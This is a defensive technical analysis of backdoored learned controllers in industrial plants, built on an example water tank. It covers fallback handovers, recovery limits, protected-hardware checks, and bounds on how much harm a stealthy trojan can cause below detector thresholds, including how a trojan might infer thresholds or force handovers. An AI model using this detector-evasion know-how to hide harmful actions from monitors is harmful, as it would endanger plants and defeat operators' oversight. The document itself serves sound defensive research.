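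Suppose a trojan has held a 10-point excess for 20 seconds at handover, when the level is 850 millimetres and the valve is at 50%. The table shows what happens next for three stored values, assuming the outflow stays constant and the valve responds immediately.

| Stored value at handover | First command | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fallback just started) | 0% | Falls to about 650 mm |
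| 60 (matched to the present command) | 50% | Rises to 877 mm, then returns |
| 40 (matched to the outflow) | 30% | Returns at once, dips to 793 mm |

When switching to a fallback controller, engineers normally match its stored value to the present command so that the valve does not jump. But after a trojan alarm, the present command is the malicious one, and matching it passes the excess on to the fallback. The stored value should instead come from before the activation. Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, suggest saving the controller's recent states and allowing for the detection delay when choosing which to restore. A CUSUM's estimate of the activation time can help with this choice.

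A gradual handover mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions, which moves the valve more smoothly than an abrupt switch. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other and that such mixtures are hard to prove safe. During the handover, the mixture would also keep applying part of the malicious command.

### The latest useful alarm

A fallback can rescue the plant only from certain states, which engineers call the fallback's region of attraction or recoverable set. An alarm is useful only if it sounds before the plant leaves that set.

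Suppose the tank's valve moves 4 percentage points a second. If it is e points too far open when the fallback starts to close it, the level rises another e²/32 millimetres before the excess is gone. For 10 points the rise is 3 millimetres, so the fallback can take over at any level up to 1,197 millimetres. If the valve is fully open when a 40% opening would match the outflow, the rise is 113 millimetres and the highest safe level is 1,087. If demand has dropped so that a 10% opening would match the outflow, the highest safe level with the valve fully open is 947. Each second of delay adds 0.25 × e millimetres to the rise. These limits hold for a fallback that closes the valve as fast as possible, and a slower one has to start earlier.

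*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) counts a system as recoverable only if a recovery strategy exists from every state in which the detector may raise its alarm. By that standard, the tank's detector is too slow if it sometimes raises its alarm at 1,100 millimetres with the valve fully open, even when its average delay is short.

For most plants, engineers can only approximate the recoverable set. If they overestimate it, the handover may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor switches away from the learned controller too early and loses performance. Jäger and colleagues reduce this loss by analysing different operating conditions separately in advance. During operation, the monitor assembles the set for the present conditions and can choose among several fallbacks. On a path-following robot, the decision took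 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Because the switch depends on the plant's state instead of a statistical alarm, it would also respond to a trojan that the detector had missed.

#### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is negative inside the plant's safe region and zero at its edge. If some available command can always stop the function from rising at the edge, the plant can be kept inside the region. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) uses such a function for both detection and recovery. The monitor estimates how fast the function is rising and raises an alarm if the rate exceeds a limit that tightens as the plant approaches the edge.

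Such a rule for the tank might limit the rise in level each second to 1% of the remaining distance to the overflow. A 10-point excess breaks the rule after 60 seconds, at 950 millimetres, and a 1-point excess breaks it after 1,500 seconds, at 1,175 millimetres. In both cases the alarm sounds 100 seconds before the tank overflows, which is enough time for an automatic handover but not for a person to respond.

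Garg and colleagues prove that such a monitor can raise false alarms but never misses an attack that would push the plant out of the safe region. They assume that disturbances stay within a known bound and that the measurements are correct. For recovery, they also assume that the actuators the attacker cannot reach are strong enough to keep the plant safe no matter how the attacker uses the others.

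One study simulated a drone with four motors, one of them under attack for up to 0.934 seconds at a time, with at least 2.238 seconds between attacks. Without the monitor, the drone crashed. With it, the drone stayed near its target height of 5 metres, though the three remaining motors could not also control the direction it faced. An older controller that always assumed an attack was under way crashed the drone even when there was none, which supports switching to cautious control only after an alarm. A trojan can stay active for as long as its trigger lasts, so the pauses between attacks made this test easier to recover from. The tank has only one valve, so recovery requires either a handover that cuts the trojan off from that valve or a second valve that the learned controller cannot command.

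### A check in protected hardware

The monitor and the switch must be safe from tampering, particularly if the trojan is separate code on the same processor. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts the check in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot alter. The protected part holds the controller's inputs and design parameters, the limits for normal behaviour, and the response to an alarm. The controller stays outside, because a small protected part is easier to verify. The limits are based on how quickly a stable loop should approach its set point, so the check, like the closed-loop residual, doesn't need a clean copy of the controller.

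Longari and colleagues tested the check on a simulated antilock brake, with an isolated second controller as the fallback. Slowing from 126 to 18 km/h normally took 62.87 metres. When an attacker changed the brake's set point from 0.12 to 0.9, the distance grew to 90.68 metres. With the check in place, the system detected the change in 0.18 seconds and the distance was 63.87 metres. A change to 0.1 took 0.88 seconds to detect, but it lengthened the braking distance by less than a metre even without the check. On a microcontroller, the check added 0.027 milliseconds to a 5-millisecond cycle when it read its limits from a stored table.

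The brake is much faster than most plants, and Longari and colleagues acknowledge that detection may be slower in slow loops. Their limits also keep narrowing towards the set point. That suits a stop lasting a few seconds, but in a tank that runs for months, ordinary noise would soon cross the limits unless the engineer set a minimum width.

### Why a restart does not remove the trojan

Restarting a compromised controller is a common defence against intruders. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares several such designs by how long the plant must go without proper control. In one, BFT++, several controllers run differently built versions of the software. An intrusion crashes one of them, which triggers a restoration from a backup. In the worst case, the crash takes two control steps and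 the restoration takes two more. At one step a second, with the valve fully open, the tank's level would rise by 60 millimetres in those four seconds.

Fu and colleagues rotate control among controllers and restart them on a schedule, so that a fresh one is always ready. Each restart loads the software from read-only storage. If an anomaly detector raises an alarm, a preset command (zero in their tests) replaces the controller's until the next switch. In their simulations, an attacker needed about a tenth of a second to break into a controller and then held its command at the maximum. A restart took one second. The system became unstable with one controller, suffered less harm with four, and stayed within bounds with eleven, each in charge for only a tenth of a second at a time. The detector helped most when there were few controllers.

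These defences depend on the stored file being clean. A restart removes code that an intruder put into the controller's memory, but a trojan learned in training is part of the network's weights, which the restart loads again. If the network has no memory of past inputs and the trigger is still present, its first command after the restart is the same malicious one. The trojan also doesn't cause a crash, so BFT++ would never start a restoration.

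Fu and colleagues do consider a compromised file. For an instantaneous attack that survives restarts, they derive a limit on how many controllers can be compromised before their guarantee fails. With the values from their simulation, the limit is one of eleven controllers. If all eleven ran the same trojaned file, rotating them would not help. Replacing the file helps only if the replacement predates the tampering or comes from an independent source.

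### When the attacker wants the alarm

If every alarm shut the plant down, an attacker could disrupt it without causing an overflow. A 10-point excess pushes a CUSUM tuned to 1σ past a threshold of 17.3 in four seconds, long before the tank is in danger. If the plant reached the trojan's trigger about every 37 days, as in the earlier example, it would shut down about ten times a year.

False alarms would cost even more. At one a week, with each stopping production for a day, the plant would lose a seventh of its output. If the operator instead allows one false shutdown in ten years across 50 loops, each loop may have only one false alarm in 500 years. For independent readings, this raises the threshold to 23.5 and the delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 35 to 47 seconds. Confirming the plant-wide rate with 95% confidence would take 30 years of operation without a false alarm. The higher threshold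 also does not prevent provoked shutdowns, because the 10-point trojan crosses it in six seconds.

Handing control to the fallback controller limits the attacker's gain to the difference between the two controllers. By Yokogawa's initial figures for Fadhili, that would be 10 to 15% of the amine and steam for as long as the fallback runs. The operator can therefore accept many more false handovers than false shutdowns. The independent safety system can reserve shutdown for physical limits such as a high level. To force a shutdown, the attacker then has to drive the plant to such a limit or falsify the safety system's own sensor.

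An attacker could also aim to cause the handover. At Yokkaichi, for example, a trigger tied to a cold spell could return the plant to conventional control in the kind of weather that conventional control handled worst. Engineers should test the fallback in those conditions.

Returning automatically to the learned controller is another risk. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, describes designs that keep checking whether the complex controller can be rebooted. If that controller contains a trojan, each return would let the trigger force another handover, which disturbs the plant. A minimum time between switches would slow this cycle, but the learned controller should stay disconnected until someone has found out why the alarm sounded.

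## How much harm can a trojan do without raising an alarm?

The fallback controller takes over only after an alarm, and a trojan whose effects stay small enough never causes one. The operator therefore needs to know how much harm a trojan can do without raising an alarm. Catching every test attack does not rule out an overflow, and a detector that misses many trojans is still valuable if those trojans can only raise the tank level slightly.

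### A measure of unnoticed harm

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, showed why detection rates don't measure how much harm an attack can do without raising an alarm. They attacked a room-size water treatment plant in which a pump doses acid to control the water's pH. A pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes, pipes and sensor probes. The team predicted the pH with a simple model and tested the prediction errors in two ways, by comparing each one with a fixed limit and by running a CUSUM. When they falsified the pH reading, both tests raised an alarm. When the pump ignored commands to switch off but reported that it was off, only the CUSUM raised one. The CUSUM also caught several random attacks, so by the usual measure its detection rate was 100%.

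Urbina and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below the threshold. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so the rate can't be used to compare detectors. They instead measured the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and plotted it against the mean time between false alarms to get a curve for each detector. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less harm at the same rate of false alarms.

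In the pH experiment, an adaptive attacker could still push the pH below 5 without raising an alarm, even against the simple kind of model that had caught every earlier attack. This took under three minutes against the simple model and more than five against a more detailed nonlinear one. No model prevented it if the attack lasted long enough. The better model gave operators more time to respond, but false alarms in this comparison came at most two minutes apart, which is far too often for a control room.

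### Tests with and without memory

The team also compared the two kinds of test on a tank in the same plant. The tank's inlet should close when the level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, an attacker who falsifies the level reading has to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. The team ran 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. With a fixed limit on single readings, the tank could spill a large amount of water unless the limit was so low that it caused many false alarms. With a CUSUM, a threshold that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill. That false alarm rate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

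A fixed limit lets the attacker use the full permitted error at every reading, because the test checks each reading separately. With a CUSUM, the attacker can push the running sum up to the threshold only once. After that, the average error can't exceed the constant that the CUSUM subtracts at each reading, so raising the threshold barely increases the harm.

CUSUM also did better on data the team recorded at a large working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The team could not attack that plant, so it used the recordings to calculate the deviations an attacker could cause undetected. Using a second, closely related signal to help predict the first reduced these deviations further, provided that the attacker controls only one of the two. In simulations of a power grid, a model of both commands and readings allowed about a tenth of the deviation that a model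 of the readings alone did. Most earlier studies in the team's survey had used tests that, unlike CUSUM, have no memory.

All these comparisons allowed false alarms at rates from several a minute to one every few hours, far more than an operator would accept. CUSUM's advantage should grow when false alarms are rarer, because a fixed limit has to be set higher as the mean time between false alarms increases.

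### What determines the limit

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derived the limit for an attacker who falsifies every sensor and knows everything about the plant and the detector. They bounded the estimation error, which is the difference between the plant's real state and the monitor's estimate of it, rather than the state itself. The error matters because a controller fed false readings holds the estimate at the target, so the real state is off target by the amount of the error.

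Both of their detectors use z, the squared residual divided by its variance, which in normal operation averages m, the number of sensors. The chi-squared detector puts a limit α on each z, and the CUSUM adds up z − b and has a threshold τ. The constant b has to be larger than m, or the sum would climb in normal operation. While the chi-squared detector stays silent, the part of the estimation error that the attacker causes settles at no more than

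c × g × √α / (1 − f)

Here g is the observer's gain times the normal size of the residual, f measures how much of a disturbance the plant carries over from one reading to the next, and c is a constant that depends on the plant. For the CUSUM, √b replaces √α, and τ drops out because its effect fades.

The plant's own dynamics can matter more than the choice of detector. The factor 1/(1 − f) is 2 if the plant carries half of each disturbance into the next time step, and 10 if it carries 90%. If f is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit. The example tank is such a case, because liquid stays in it until a valve lets it out. There, the detector can limit only how fast the error grows.

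The tank's observer has a gain of 0.2 and a residual of 1.1 millimetres. With a chi-squared detector set to one false alarm a day, this speed is about 1 millimetre a second, so an intruder who falsified the level could hide a rise of 400 millimetres within about 7 minutes. With a CUSUM and b = 2, the speed is about 0.3 millimetres a second, and the same rise takes about 21 minutes.

Murguia and Ruths tested the formulas on a simulated chemical reactor with a heat exchanger and three sensors. With false alarms allowed on 2% of readings, the limit on the error was 1.28 times as large for the chi-squared detector as for the CUSUM. Simulated attacks stayed within the calculated limits for both detectors. Raising the chi-squared detector's alarm threshold to give one false alarm in 86,400 readings would increase the ratio to about 2.1.

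In Murguia and Ruths's analysis, the CUSUM has another advantage. An attacker must know the sum's current value to use all the room left below the alarm threshold, and that value is never sent over the network. To reconstruct it, the attacker would need every reading since the CUSUM started. They assumed the attacker knew the value anyway, to obtain a worst case.

#### From estimation errors to dangerous states

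Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, calculated an ellipsoid containing every plant state an attacker could reach without raising an alarm, then measured its distance from the states that would damage the plant. If the distance is positive, no undetected attack of the kind studied can reach a dangerous state. A negative distance is inconclusive, because the ellipsoid also contains states the attacker cannot reach. The table gives the result for their example, a plant with three sensors.

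| Falsified sensors | Distance to dangerous states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 |
| 2 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 8.60 |
| 1 and 3 | 6.85 |
| 1 and 2 | −2.38 |
| 2 and 3 | −6.67 |
| All three | −23.01 |

Every combination without sensor 2 has a positive distance, so protecting that one sensor would guarantee safety in this example. The calculation assumes a linear plant and disturbances with a known maximum. For a learned controller, an engineer could repeat the calculation with valves in place of sensors to find which valves the controller should not command alone.

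A trojan can escape notice by causing no alarms or by leaving the alarm rate exactly as it is in normal operation. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes the two and calls the second kind hidden attacks. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* bounds the estimation error that hidden attacks can cause. The difference matters most for detectors with frequent false alarms. If a detector normally raises one every 170 minutes, the probability of a whole day without any is about 0.02%, so their absence would itself be a warning. For a detector with one false alarm a year, a day without alarms is normal.

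### When the attacker is inside the controller

These limits apply to false sensor readings but not to a trojan, because the observer's residual does not respond to a command that the plant carries out. The observer therefore allows any deviation that the valve can produce, whatever the threshold. Urbina and colleagues named the controller as one of three places to attack, but they measured only attacks on sensors and actuators. The residual responded in their actuator simulations because they assumed that the detector received the original command instead of the altered one.

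Those simulations also had a healthy controller counteracting the attacker, who was disturbing the frequency of a power grid. The usual kind of controller, which accumulates past errors, brought the frequency back to 60 hertz. No attack remained undetected in the long run, although the temporary deviation could still be large. A simpler controller, which reacts only to the present error, left a lasting deviation. A trojaned controller provides no such correction for the valves it commands, though conventional controllers elsewhere in the plant might still correct part of the harm.

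The limit on a trojan therefore has to come from the commands or from the closed-loop residual. For the commands, it follows from the fact that S is never smaller than the total log-likelihood ratio of the last n readings, for any n. If the CUSUM assumes a shift of μ standard deviations and has a threshold of h, silence means that the last n residuals add up to less than

σ × (h/μ + n × μ/2)

In the tank, with a scatter of 2 points, an assumed shift of 1σ and a threshold of 17.3 for one false alarm a year, the commands can deviate by a total of about 35 + n points in n seconds without an alarm. The level can therefore rise by at most about 9 + 0.25 × n millimetres in that time, so a rise of 400 millimetres takes at least 26 minutes. This limit holds for every pattern of commands, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the threshold and the current value of S. The table gives the shortest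 time in which the tank could overflow without the test on the commands raising an alarm, at one false alarm a year.

| Test on the commands | 2-point scatter | 10-point scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on single readings | 2.5 min | 30 s |
| CUSUM tuned to 1σ | 26 min | 5 min |
| CUSUM tuned to 0.2σ | 2 h | 12 min |

By the measure of Urbina and colleagues, the CUSUM's curve for the tank is almost flat. If the operator accepts one false alarm a day instead of one a year, the shortest time for the CUSUM tuned to 1σ lengthens by about 12 seconds out of 26 minutes. The shortest time for the limit on single readings lengthens from about 2.5 minutes to about 3.

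The bottom row looks best but requires the most accurate reference. The sum in a CUSUM tuned to 0.2σ climbs in normal operation if the reference is wrong by more than 0.1σ. With a 2-point scatter, that is 0.2 points of valve opening, or a flow meter error of 0.5% when the valve is at 40%. Correlated residuals also weaken the limit. A correlation of 0.9 requires a threshold 19 times higher, which cuts the 26 minutes in the table to about 16.

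A CUSUM tuned to a small shift also allows more harm from a sudden, large one, because the term h/μ grows as μ shrinks. With the test tuned to 0.2σ and a scatter of 2 points, a trojan could raise the level by about 43 millimetres at once, compared with 9 millimetres at 1σ. Running both tests side by side gives the tighter of the two limits at each moment, but requires slightly higher thresholds.

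For overflow alone, the closed-loop residual gives a much stronger limit. If the alarm sounds whenever the level is 14 millimetres above its target, and the level reading is accurate, a trojan can't raise the level further without setting off the alarm, however long it stays active. The limit on the commands matters where the harm builds up in a quantity that no sensor measures or where the plant reacts slowly.

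Neither limit prevents a small, permanent loss. A CUSUM tuned to detect a 1σ shift tolerates an average shift of almost 0.5σ indefinitely. If the valve opening has a scatter of 2 points, that is a shift of almost 1 point. On a steam valve that normally stands at 40%, this could mean using about 2.5% more steam for years while every measured temperature stays close to its target. The extra steam would show up in the energy bill, and an annual comparison of steam use with production might reveal it sooner than a test on each second's commands.

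### How long a plant stays safe

The limits so far assume that the detector receives at least one signal the attacker hasn't altered. Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) dropped this assumption in *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their attacker can alter every command and sensor reading, and can make the readings statistically identical to those of normal operation. No test on the readings can detect such an attack, so they calculated how long the plant would stay safe during one.

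One way to bound the harm uses the physical limits of the actuators as well as the detector. A pump can run only so fast, so the plant needs time to reach a dangerous state. The method encloses the plant's possible states in a region that grows by at most a fixed factor in each time step under attack and shrinks by another factor in each step without one. It adds a margin for random disturbances, chosen so that the plant stays inside the region with a given probability. This gives a conservative limit on the total time under attack.

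Researchers applied the method to a simulated process with four connected tanks, two pumps and one command every 2 seconds. The plant counted as safe while every level stayed within 30 centimetres of its normal value. One recovery plan alternated two steps guaranteed to be free of attack with two in which an attack was possible. This plan stayed under the method's limit, so the plant was safe with a probability of at least 99%. Another plan allowed eight vulnerable steps after every two safe ones, and the method could not guarantee its safety. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps with the longest permitted attack, no tank overflowed.

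For compromised control software, the result holds only if the estimator and the detector stay intact, for example in a protected part of the computer, and if the recovery plan creates periods without an attack. A restart doesn't remove a trojan from the stored network, so those periods would have to come from a fallback controller that takes over on a schedule.

In the example tank, a trojan could open the valve fully when 40% was enough, so the fallback would have to take over within 19 seconds. It would then need about a minute to bring the level back to 800 millimetres. Even without a trojan, the learned controller would therefore run the tank for less than a quarter of the time. This makes actuator limits alone a poor basis for everyday operation, but they are more useful for choosing the valve's capacity. A smaller inlet valve that could exceed normal demand by only 20 points would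 raise the time to overflow from 27 to 80 seconds.

### Attackers who know the detector

The calculated limits assume that the attacker knows things a trojan may not. A trojan can't adapt to a threshold that the operator sets after training unless the controller's inputs reveal it.

A trojan may be able to work out the alarm threshold from the controller's inputs. The urgency of an alarm in the tank suggests that the threshold should depend on the operating mode or the level, and the controller receives these measurements too. If the attacker knew the threshold rule, the trojan could use them to calculate the current threshold. The same applies if the controller receives the alarm status as an input. An operator can prevent this by withholding the alarm status from the controller and the threshold rule from the controller's supplier.

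The supplier may still guess the threshold, because the process history a customer sends for training shows how much the plant's readings normally scatter. Keeping the threshold secret also helps little in the tank, since the CUSUM's limit hardly depends on it. The shift size that the CUSUM assumes and the reference for normal commands matter more.

A trojan can't foresee the load, a point Urbina and colleagues make about attacks on actuators. They gave their simulated attacker exact knowledge of how much electricity consumers would use in the next moment, which nobody has in practice. Without that knowledge, an attacker has to leave a margin to avoid an alarm, because a change in demand can push the detector's statistic over the threshold. The harm a real trojan could do unnoticed is therefore probably smaller than the calculated limits.

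Tests against informed attackers cover only parts of the problem. Urbina and colleagues included real equipment in their tests, but their attacker was at the sensors. Recent trojan research is mostly about games. In 2026, Guo and Huang measured their adaptive attacker's detection and game performance, not physical harm, and Yu and colleagues have not yet tested BehaviorGuard against an adaptive attacker. The 2025 proof by Xue and colleagues applies only to a control loop without noise, and noise in a real plant can hide small signals.

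None of these studies reports a curve of undetected harm against false alarms for its trojan detector, so the figures for a trojan in the tank controller are still calculated, not measured. A learned anomaly detector can also contain a trojan, and a harm limit calculated for a clean detector would not hold for a compromised one.
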